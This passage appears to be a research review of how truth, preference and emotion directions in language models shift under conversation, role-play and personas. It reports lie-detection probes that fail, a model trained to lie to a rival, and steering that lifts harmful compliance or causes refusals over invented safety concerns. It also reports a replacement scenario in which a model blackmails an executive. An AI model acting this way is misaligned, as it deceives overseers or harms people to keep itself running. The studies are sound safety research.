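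The same set-up can test the other accounts. If ordinary activations lie on a curve, steering along the curve should keep raising the log-odds after steering in a straight line has begun to lower them. If the cylindrical hypothesis is right, rotating the off-axis part of the vector around each prompt's axis, without changing its length, should make steering work better on some prompts and worse on others. If leaving the usual range of activations causes the breakdown, the text should become incoherent at about the same distance from ordinary activations for every prompt, even where the angles differ.

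## How conversation and role-play change what a direction means

If a direction represents factuality, a true answer should project further along it than a false one, whether the question opens a conversation or comes after an hour of role-play. Researchers usually find such directions with short, isolated prompts. Anyone who uses one to detect false statements in a conversation assumes it still represents factuality there.

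Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this assumption, mostly on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They fitted a factuality direction on isolated questions, then tracked how true and false answers scored on it during several conversations. False answers about the conversation's topic often ended up scoring as more factual than true ones.

### The margin score

The researchers needed yes/no questions for which "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often, because otherwise a direction for "Yes" could be mistaken for one for factuality. They had a language model write questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became true, and they removed ambiguous questions by hand. Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions were about the topic of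 a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

They presented every question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", as though the model had given that answer. They recorded the activation at the answer token and fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether the answer was factual. If φ(q, a) is the log-odds that the regression gives to answer a being factual, the margin score is

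margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the other answer, and the sum runs over all questions. The invented scores below show how it can turn negative.

| Question | Factual answer | Before: factual / other | Difference | After: factual / other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you experience qualia? | No | 2 / −1 | 3 | −3 / 1 | −4 |
| Do you lack conscious experiences? | Yes | 1 / −1 | 2 | 0 / −1 | 1 |
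| Margin | | | 5 | | −3 |

The margin after the conversation is negative even though the answers to the second question are still in the right order. A negative margin therefore means the answers have reversed on balance, not necessarily on every question. The subtraction cancels any shift that affects both answers equally.

### Opposite day

The first test used a direction fitted on questions with no conversation before them. The researchers then added a prompt in which the user announces "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two example questions with reversed answers. The margin on new science questions fell sharply after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way, also reversed. Both reversals also occurred in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

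One explanation is that the direction tracked the answer the model was expected to give. Without a conversation, that is nearly always the true answer, so the fitting data can't separate the two. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions, labelled the answers by whether they were actually true, and refitted the direction. On opposite day, the expected answer to "Is the Earth larger than the sun?" is "Yes", but "No" is still labelled as factual. They used directions fitted this way for the main conversation tests.

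### Replaying a conversation

One of the conversations was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The researchers replayed both scripts as though Gemma had written them, then tested the questions again. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative.

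Gemma's own answers changed too. The table gives the share that were correct.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The reversal appeared as soon as factuality became readable, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted in later layers. It also appeared when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side as closely as they could.

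The direction refitted without opposite-day examples still changed in much the same way during both conversations. Contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a truth direction without using labels, did no better. The researchers kept the 70 of 100 runs that classified isolated generic questions well. After a conversation, the directions from these runs often scored below chance on questions about that conversation's topic, and sometimes on generic facts too.

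### Stories, arguments and model size

The researchers tested whether a story about a conscious model would reverse the scores as the conversations had. They used two science-fiction stories, each presented as something the model had written at a user's request. A story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the margin very little. One about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations had.

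In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. A change of role could also undo part of an earlier reversal. When the researchers ended the chakra conversation with a turn in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticises them, the margin for chakra questions recovered substantially but stayed below zero. The margin for generic facts unexpectedly fell, but Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

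The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Model size could explain this, or the smallest model may make less use of a long context. Results from Qwen3 14B were inconclusive because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation.

### Opposite effects from the same push

All these scores come from activations recorded after the answer was in the text, so they can't show that the direction helped to produce the answer. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In an appendix, they therefore fitted a different direction at the token before the answer to predict whether the answer should be "Yes". Pushing the activations along this direction in an empty context made Gemma more likely to say "Yes". On the chakra questions, the same push after the chakra conversation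 made "No" more likely. On the consciousness questions, the push had similar effects with and without the conversation.

The chakra result contradicts a fixed linear readout. Under such a readout, the same push would shift the log-odds equally in every context, so a conversation could change the starting point but not the sign of the push's effect. The sign can change only if the later layers respond differently to the same push.

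This is better evidence about behaviour than the reversed margin, but it comes from one of two conversations and concerns a different direction at a different token. The study also covers only a few conversations and concepts. Asking the model a question may itself change the role it is playing. The researchers did not identify the mechanism behind the reversals.

### Belief, role or mislabelled direction

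The conversation may have changed what the model represents as true. If so, the new reading should persist when the model changes roles, and the model should defend the new claim and reason from it. Two results count against this explanation. The reading changed with each speaker in the two-sided argument, and it partly recovered after a single critical exchange.

The model may instead be playing a character, with the reading following whatever that character would call true. Lampinen and colleagues favour this interpretation, which explains the argument, the weak effect of stories, and why scripts written by another model worked nearly as well as Gemma's own replies.

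It is also possible that the direction encoded something that usually accompanies truth, such as whether a reply suits the current role, rather than factuality itself. If so, a direction fitted on better data should rank true answers above false ones throughout the same conversation. This is compatible with the role-play account, since an ordinary assistant would usually say what is true.

Context affects truth directions even without role-play. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed supporting or contradicting sentences before a statement and found that the probes' readings changed, often even when the context should have made no difference. Moving a premise's activation along the direction also shifted a later statement's position along it. So the model seems to use the direction to draw conclusions from the text, rather than merely producing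 it as a by-product of the answer.

### Probes that confuse truth with the expected answer

A model can appear to have lost knowledge when a direction is mislabelled. In the controlled game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies could be tracking either the true bit or the prescribed answer, because the two are always equal there. With rivals they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.1 for the true bit therefore scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

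Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival conversations, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the information about truth.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so its advantage may not come entirely from separating the two labels. It may also have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe could still read the bit, but only in deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying. No model lied reliably in that version.

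Refitting a factuality direction on opposite-day questions follows the same idea. The truth matches the expected answer on ordinary days and contradicts it on opposite day, so no weighted sum of the expected answer and whether it is opposite day gives the truth. The refitted direction must therefore have used some other information, and it still reversed during the conversations. Confusion between truth and the answer required by one instruction is not enough to explain that reversal.

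### Why refitting the probe can mislead

Refitting a probe in every context can also make its performance less consistent. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of an instruction to deceive a rival. Probes refitted for each variant on conversations with allies had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 when tested on conversations with the rival. A single probe fitted on a reference instruction and left unchanged had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one variant, both probes were perfect with allies, but on the same trials with the rival the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986.

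*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion. Directions from neighbouring turns were the most alike, and similarity increased as the discussion continued. Some of the difference between turns may come from fitting directions to very little data, since a turn needed only five examples of each class to be included. The reversals in Gemma 3 don't have this problem, because the same direction was used for the whole conversation.

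The same issue affects *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025). Llama-3.1-8B judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly when told to be truthful and 10% when told to deceive. Linear probes could predict the answer the model was supposed to give under both instructions and a neutral one. Long and colleagues conclude that the factual information survives and that later layers reverse the answer. But they trained separate probes for each instruction. When the model should always give the false answer, a probe can predict that answer using either the truth or the planned reply, so high accuracy doesn't show which one it used.

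They also measured what the instruction changes using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of active features drawn from a large dictionary. In Llama, the features under deceptive instructions differed most sharply from those under truthful ones around layers 10 to 15 of 32. Truthful and neutral instructions produced similar features throughout.

Refitting a probe sometimes works better than keeping it fixed. Jayabahu applied a probe fitted on prompts that stated a bit to a task where the model had to infer the bit, and the probe's AUROC fell to 0.282 in one model. Probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000.

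### Truth probes under false personas

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested published probes on role-play. Three models answered questions as 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. The models also answered the same questions as ordinary assistants. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently said.

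In the first comparison, true answers followed an assistant prompt and false ones followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt. They also built a test in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answer was either (13) or [11]. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

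| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus questions with an order to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

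The researchers trained their own probe, shown in the last row, on data designed to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its performance under the persona prompt is more informative, because they didn't train it on those personas. Several other probes scored low, which supports the view that they had learned something other than truth. That something isn't necessarily obedience. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but had an AUROC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

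Gemma 3 27B, whose factuality direction reversed during conversations, was also one of the three models tested. The new probe's AUROC never fell below 0.900 on it, although the probe's training data closely resemble the opposite-day questions. The difference between the two results could come from the length of the conversations, the less settled questions about consciousness, or the details of the fitting. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions and name longer conversations as future work. Running their probe on the chakra conversation would directly test whether a better direction avoids the reversal.

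*Telling FIBS* (2026) judges deception probes more favourably, using a test that needs no persona. The researchers keep only multiple-choice questions that the model answers identically ten times out of ten, which establishes its normal answer, and then add a hint that leads it to change that answer. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares probes trained on lies a model was instructed to tell with probes trained on lies a model told unprompted. The comparison matters because most training data for these probes come from models told to lie.

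### Whether the model defends what it says

Probe readings alone can't settle whether the belief account is correct, because their meaning is in dispute. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* adds a behavioural test. The researchers inserted a false claim as the model's own statement, such as one that Darwin would have accepted, and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also calibrated a truth probe so that typical false statements scored 0 and typical true ones scored 1.

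Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned on answers from historical characters, defended such claims only 14% of the time, and their probe scores rose by 0.05. It often withdrew the claim while staying in character. A more thorough character-training method raised the defence rate to 62% and the probe score by 0.12. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave broadly. A model trained this way defended 56% of false claims from a wider set of topics, and the probe scores of false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. So training can produce something closer to a change of belief, but playing a character usually doesn't.

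Prompted characters also left the probe's readings mostly unchanged, unlike the chakra and consciousness conversations, which reversed them. False claims that the character would have believed scored as less false than other false claims on the same topics, but they still scored as false. The researchers probed most statements in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues probed answers in the model's turn. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the contrasting results, because moving the statements to the model's turn made little difference. Challenging Gemma's answers after the chakra conversation would show whether it was committed to them or only role-playing.

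### How framing changes a decision

Reframing a prompt can be a much smaller change than giving the model a new persona. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) took two-option dilemmas about morality, medical triage, law and conflicting duties, and tried to change their presentation without changing the facts. One framing emphasised certain values, another set short-term against long-term consequences, and a third described one option more vividly. They designed each framing to favour the option the model had originally rejected. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed after reframing, followed by the percentage that changed after a plain paraphrase.

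| Framing | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9 / 18.0 | 36.3 / 21.4 | 47.2 / 21.5 |
| Time | 30.2 / 23.3 | 23.0 / 15.9 | 37.9 / 19.8 |
| Vividness | 17.4 / 18.5 | 8.6 / 11.3 | 14.0 / 14.0 |

Vividness changed no more decisions than paraphrasing did. The effect of values is clearer, but the framings may not fully preserve the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a post unsafe for people", which arguably adds a claim about danger. A language model gave the framings high scores for preserving the facts.

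Hwang and colleagues used the logit lens to see where in the network the choice changed. This method applies the model's output matrix to activations from earlier layers as though they came from the last. At each layer, they measured how far the framing reduced the original option's lead over the alternative. Cases where the decision changed differed from the others on this measure mainly in the middle to final layers. Some difference at the end is unavoidable because the final scores determine the choice, and the logit lens can miss information that earlier layers hold in another form. The result is therefore compatible with deceptive instructions changing features much earlier, before any effect on the choice becomes visible.

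They then tried to make decisions more stable by telling the model to rely on its core values, adding a vector taken from its description of those values, and removing the activation's components along four directions that changed most with time and vividness framings. Across all framings, the share of decisions that changed fell from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen. Simply telling the models to be objective had raised the share above 50%, about what random choices would produce.

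For Llama under the time framing, the full method reduced the rate of changed decisions from 30.2% to 13.3%. When the researchers did not remove the four directions, the rate rose to 45.6%, which suggests that this framing moves activations in similar ways across many dilemmas. When they removed the directions and added the value vector but left out the written instruction, the rate rose to 39.0%. The changes to the activations therefore stabilised the decisions only when the prompt changed as well.

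## Directions that predict and control choices across personas

A factuality direction that reverses during role-play is a problem for a linear account, because facts don't depend on who is speaking. Preferences, however, vary with the speaker, so if a direction encodes how much the current character favours a task, its readings should change along with the character's choices when the character changes.

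In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single direction can both predict and control a behaviour under different personas in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. Their Gemma results are probably the best evidence so far that it can.

### From choices to utilities

The researchers showed a model two tasks and asked it to choose one and complete it. The tasks came from five collections, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. "Preference" here means only that the model reliably picks some tasks over others.

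They then gave each task a score, called its utility and written μ, using a model of choice named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 84%. The fitting method is maximum likelihood, which looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. If the model chose A over B in k of n comparisons, that pair contributes

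k log Φ(μ_A − μ_B) + (n − k) log[1 − Φ(μ_A − μ_B)]

to the log-likelihood, and the method maximises the sum over all pairs.

Suppose a model chooses between a mathematical proof, a spreadsheet and a scam email, with ten comparisons for each pair. The counts below are invented.

| Pair | Observed | Predicted by the fitted utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Proof over spreadsheet | 8 of 10 | 75% |
| Spreadsheet over scam | 7 of 10 | 64% |
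| Proof over scam | 8 of 10 | 85% |

Taken alone, the top two rows would put the proof's utility 0.84 above the spreadsheet's and the spreadsheet's 0.52 above the scam's. The proof would then be 1.37 above the scam and be chosen over it 91% of the time, but it was chosen only 80% of the time. No set of utilities matches all three rows, so we fit them by maximum likelihood. Only differences matter, so we can set the spreadsheet to 0. The best fit is then 0.66 for the proof and −0.37 for the scam. These values make the 30 choices about 1.5 times as probable as 0.84 and −0.52 do.

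Comparing every pair is impractical with thousands of tasks. An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used about 15 comparisons per task, chosen by an algorithm that favoured pairs whose current utility estimates were close. Repeating the procedure with different random seeds gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the original ones.

### Predicting the utility of new tasks

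Gilg and colleagues showed the model one task at a time, recorded the activation at the end of the user's message, and trained a ridge regression probe to predict the task's utility from that activation. The model had no second task to compare, so the probe couldn't just detect a choice the model had already made. On tasks held out of training, predicted and fitted utilities correlated at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen.

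Gemma tends to choose mathematics and fiction and to avoid harmful requests, so a probe that only recognised mathematics would predict many of its choices without detecting any preference. The researchers checked for this in two ways. They held out each of 14 topics in turn, trained the probe on the rest and predicted utilities for the missing topic. They also trained the same kind of probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a text into a vector describing its content.

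In the earlier write-up, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the probe's correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.82 when a topic was left out of training, while the text encoder's correlation on new topics was 0.35. A commenter objected that this encoder, with 22 million parameters, was too small for a fair comparison, and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The paper uses that much larger encoder, and the probe still predicted better in both models, by a wider margin on new topics.

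The researchers fitted the encoder's probe to the same utilities, so the encoder is not a purely descriptive baseline. The encoder did better than the preference probe on one later test, which involved separating harmful from benign requests at the end of the user's message. The comparison still shows that the model's own activations add something to a good description of the task.

The direction also depends somewhat on which tasks are used to fit it. Gilg and colleagues refitted everything five times, leaving out a different one of the five collections each time. The new directions had cosines of 0.71 to 0.96 with the original.

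### Following changes in preference

In a more demanding check, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences with prompts such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese". For each task, they measured the change in how often the model chose it and the change in its probe score. On tasks about the named subject, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. In the earlier write-up, the utilities fitted under such prompts correlated at only 0.11 with the ordinary ones, but the unchanged probe still predicted the new utilities at 0.63.

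An instruction to like cheese may also make any mention of cheese stand out, so the researchers set preferences against each other. They told the model that it hated cheese and offered it a maths problem about cheese, or told it that it loved cheese and found maths tedious. The correlations were 0.86 and 0.88. They also wrote ten-sentence biographies that differed in only one sentence, which expressed either a liking or a dislike for some subject. When they compared the two versions, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases in Gemma and in 26 of 28 in Qwen.

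The next experiments used role-play, with an evil persona called Damien Kross, a sadist who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. In Gemma, measured at the end of a prewritten assistant reply, the score of harmful items minus that of benign items rose from −4.52 for the ordinary assistant to +1.15 for Kross. The text encoder showed no such reversal. Gemma's scores for factual claims also reversed. At the end of the user's message, true claims normally scored 1.9 standard deviations above false ones, but under a persona that lies compulsively they scored 1.84 below.

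These reversals support the account, which predicts that the readings will follow the persona, though they would count against a direction meant to track factuality. But the reversal on harm appeared in only one of four settings. In the other three, at the end of the user's message in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign, which is only part of the change predicted for a persona that favours harmful tasks.

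### Pushing the choice

To steer a choice, Gilg and colleagues put both tasks in the prompt, added the direction to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. They did this at layer 23 of Gemma's 62 layers, on 150 pairs of tasks. As they raised the steering strength from −0.06 to +0.06 times the average activation length, the probability that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99.

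The random-direction control in the earlier write-up gives some idea of how specific the steering effect is to the preference direction. In 300 pairs where Gemma's choice was uncertain, the preference direction moved the probability by about 17 percentage points, while random directions moved it by −0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3. The small standard deviation is more informative than the average, which would be near zero even if individual random directions had large effects, since each is as likely to favour one task as the other. That experiment used the direction from layer 31, which may be why its effect was much weaker than the one in the paper.

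The experiment's design largely guarantees the curve's sign symmetry, so the symmetry is weaker evidence than it looks. Raising task A and lowering task B at strength 0.05 is the same intervention as raising B and lowering A at −0.05. If the researchers score each pair from both sides, the probabilities at opposite strengths have to add up to 1, whatever the direction encodes. With the evil persona, the probabilities at the two ends of the curve were 0.059 and 0.941, which add up to 1.

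Steering only one of the two tasks is a fairer test. This moved the choice probability by about 0.5 in total, instead of nearly 1. Positive and negative steering had effects of similar size when at least one task in the pair was harmful, but when both were benign, almost all of the effect came from negative steering, which made a task less likely to be chosen. Positive steering left the task's probability at about 0.5, the average for an unsteered task when each pair is counted once for each task. So for the ordinary assistant, sign symmetry fails on pairs of benign tasks, even though the probability had plenty of room to rise.

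The researchers chose layer 23 from a trial on 50 pairs with strengths up to 0.05, and added a strength of 0.06 after inspecting the results on the 150 pairs. Thirty-eight of the 150 pairs shared at least one task with the trial. The late addition probably matters little for the conclusion, because the effect was already very large at 0.05, but it makes the endpoints of 0.01 and 0.99 exploratory.

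### Reading and steering at different depths

The probe predicted preferences best between layers 26 and 35, but steering worked best at layer 23 and had almost no effect beyond layer 35. Gilg and colleagues suggest this is because the model evaluates the tasks at their own tokens, then stores its choice at the token that closes the user's message. Later layers would then read the choice from that token, so steering the task tokens in those layers would come too late to change it.

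They tested whether the closing token's activation stores the model's choice. They gave the model a pair of tasks in one order, then in the opposite order, and copied that activation from the second run into the first. If it stores the choice, the model should switch tasks. Copying at a single layer almost never made the model switch up to layer 24, made it switch more than half the time from layer 28 to 34, and almost never made it switch from layer 35 on.

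The token partly stores the position of the chosen task. In a smaller set of prompts, copying its activation at all layers switched 84% of choices. When the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, copying still switched 31%, as though the activation encoded "choose the second task" regardless of what that task was. When they kept the tasks and only renamed the labels, copying switched 75%.

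The results support a family of related preference directions more directly than they support a single preference vector. Probes from layer 26 onwards point in similar directions, but those from early layers are nearly at right angles to the late ones. The paper steers choices with a probe from layer 23, steers open-ended answers with one from layer 25, and tests transfer between personas with one from layer 32.

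The direction isn't necessary for the model's choices, either. When the researchers removed the activations' component along it, 98–99% of choices stayed the same, even at layer 23. Removing a random direction left only 75% to about 96% the same. Gilg and colleagues take this to mean that the computation is spread over many other directions. But the comparison doesn't control for how far each removal moves the activations, and a random direction may overlap more with large components that all of Gemma's activations share.

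The steering result also failed to carry over to Qwen, which leaves Gemma as the only model so far in which a direction both predicts and controls choices. In a pilot with ten pairs and six layers, steering Qwen at a strength of 0.05 moved choices by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, even though Qwen's probe was more accurate. Raising the strength to twice the activation's length didn't help. Steering at a single layer may work poorly in Qwen-3.5-122B because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components.

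### Carrying the assistant's probe to other personas

To test transfer, the researchers picked six personas with clearly different preferences: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, Damien Kross, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They measured each persona's utilities separately and applied the probe trained on the ordinary assistant to activations recorded under each persona's prompt.

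A probe that went on predicting the assistant's preferences would still do fairly well on personas that resemble the assistant, so the baseline is the correlation between the assistant's utilities and the persona's. For Kross this was −0.146, which means the assistant's ranking would have predicted his preferences slightly worse than chance. The probe's predictions correlated with his utilities at 0.243. The probe beat this baseline in all 42 source-target pairs of the seven characters, with an average correlation of about 0.44.

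That is real transfer, but a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only 6% of the variance in Kross's utilities. The predictions also matched the training persona better than the persona being tested. With the assistant excluded, they had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and 0.43 with the tested persona's. The earlier write-up found −0.16 for the sadist with a slightly different set-up, so even the sign of this result depends on details of the set-up. Training on more varied personas helped. With 2,000 tasks in total, going from one training persona to four raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71.

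The probes for different personas looked almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09. But two probes can detect the same concept and weight noise differently, so this is weaker evidence against a shared representation than it seems. Multiplying each probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, as Haufe's group proposed for brain imaging, would give a more informative comparison.

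Results were mixed when characters were fine-tuned into the model's weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary assistant's probe beat the baseline on all eleven fine-tuned characters, though the researchers picked the best layer for each character. In Qwen, where the researchers trained a sadist themselves, the assistant's probe scored −0.10 on the sadist's utilities and the sadist's probe scored 0.05 on the assistant's, compared with 0.94 and 0.71 on their own characters. Probes that transfer between prompted personas may therefore not transfer to a model whose character has changed through training.

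Steering transferred across personas more completely than prediction did. Using the direction found with the ordinary assistant to steer both tasks moved Gemma's choices across nearly the whole range under all six personas.

### Open-ended answers and the active persona

Steering along the same direction also changes how Gemma responds to ordinary requests. At a steering strength of −0.05, it refused harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns. At +0.05, it stated preferences of its own and sometimes turned down work as beneath it. It also complied with 65% of a set of harmful requests, all of which it refused without steering.

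Under the evil persona, steering with a strength of 0.03 raised a judge's rating of how evil the answers were from 3.14 to 4.9. The ordinary assistant's rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, at every strength. If the direction encoded evil, steering should have raised the assistant's rating too. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the direction amplifies whichever character is active. This fits the view that it encodes preferences, since a sadist and an assistant would behave differently when acting more strongly on their preferences.

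A simpler explanation for part of this is that steering may only have stopped the model from refusing the evil role, and the evil prompt then produced the in-character answers. When asked what makes a meaningful life, Gemma with the evil prompt and no steering replied that it was a harmless assistant and would not play the role. With steering, it answered in character. The researchers report the rise in ratings for questions about the model itself, where they say there is nothing to refuse, but this example shows that the model could still refuse the role. A better test would keep only questions that the model with the evil prompt already answers in character without steering.

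### Preference or compliance

The direction could also encode compliance with the prompt. A persona prompt is in effect an instruction about what to like, so a direction that made the model follow instructions more closely would track those likes.

The best evidence against this compliance explanation comes from steering the evil persona, Kross, as he chose between a harmful and a benign task. If steering only made him comply more with the persona prompt, it should push him towards the harmful task whichever task the researchers steered. Instead, he chose the benign task when they steered towards it. Steering worked almost as well when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier turn, with choice rates ranging from 0.099 to 0.901. They also trained the probe without any persona prompt, although a compliance feature could still correlate with the assistant's preferences.

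This rules out one kind of compliance, but the direction might still mark a task as the one to carry out, or encode how ready the model is to do what a piece of text asks. A readiness direction would predict which tasks the model picks, switch choices when applied to a task's tokens, cause refusals when subtracted and override them when added. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't exclude every explanation based on instruction-following or on how much a task stands out.

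Another of their experiments fits the readiness interpretation less well. They gave Gemma long prompts containing an ethical problem, such as a finance chief wanting help with an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced acquisition, and matching versions without the problem. Subtracting the direction at the relevant passage of the harmless versions made the model raise made-up ethical concerns in 49% of runs, compared with 2% when they subtracted it at a neutral passage of similar length. The direction seems to affect how the model judges a described event as well as whether it does a task.

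Testing choices between outcomes that require no work from the model would further separate the two explanations. If steering changes which of two events the model chooses, readiness to perform a task can't fully explain the effect. A preference found this way might still not affect the model's behaviour outside the questionnaire.

### Emotion directions that were not fitted to choices

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) took a different approach to studying preferences. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they computed directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about characters who felt it. The researchers averaged the activations over these stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions of variation found in neutral text.

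They then wrote 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and asked the model which it would prefer in every pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. The projection of an activity's tokens onto the "blissful" direction correlated with its score at 0.71, and the projection onto "hostile" at −0.74. These correlations are weaker than Gilg's, but they are more independent evidence because the emotion directions were not fitted to any choices.

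In the steering test, the researchers shifted the model's activations along an emotion direction for half the activities and left the other half unsteered. Steering with the "blissful" direction raised an activity's score by 212 Elo points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would then be chosen 77% of the time after "blissful" steering and 15% after "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between projection and preference predicted the size of the steering effect (r = 0.85).

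Pleasant emotions have similar directions to one another, as do unpleasant ones, so the 35 emotions are not independent confirmations. One general direction from bad to good might produce most of the correlation across them. The steering was also far stronger than Gilg's, at half the average activation length over several layers.

More specific behaviours give better evidence that the individual emotions matter. The researchers tested an earlier snapshot of the model in a scenario where an AI assistant about to be replaced finds compromising information about an executive. The model used blackmail in 22% of runs without steering, in 72% with the "desperate" direction added at a strength of 0.05, and in none with "desperate" subtracted or "calm" added. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, which a single bad-to-good direction can't explain.

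Steering with the "angry" direction raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025 and lowered it after that. In strongly steered runs, the model exposed the executive's affair to the whole company, which left nothing to blackmail him with, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the effect of anger reversed.

Sofroniew and colleagues found nearly the same vectors for the current speaker's emotions whether the speaker was the user, the assistant or an unnamed person. They found a separate, almost perpendicular set for the other speaker's emotions, but no direction that represented one character's mood throughout a conversation. If preferences work in a similar way, a shared direction would represent the preferences of whoever is speaking, which is roughly what Gilg and colleagues found.

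Sofroniew and colleagues call the result "functional emotions" and say that it does not imply any felt experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes even the functional label, because it finds no sign of the changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions produce in animals. It accepts that the representations change the output, and its objection does not affect the steering results.

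### Persona vectors and the assistant axis

If directions can represent preferences and emotions, they may also reveal which character a model is playing. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a method by Chen and colleagues that needs only a written description of a trait such as sycophancy. The method generates answers with and without the trait, takes the mean difference between their activations, and uses the resulting vector to monitor or steer the trait. Monitoring works only if the projection of activations onto this vector predicts the model's later behaviour.

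Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied a more general direction. They had three models answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The assistant axis is the average activation for the ordinary assistant minus the average over the roles the model fully adopted. Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim a human name or a life story, and stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

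To test prediction, the researchers opened 2,750 conversations with a role and an unrelated question, then followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, each in a separate run. The projection in the opening turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn, so it accounts for 15–27% of the variation in that rate.

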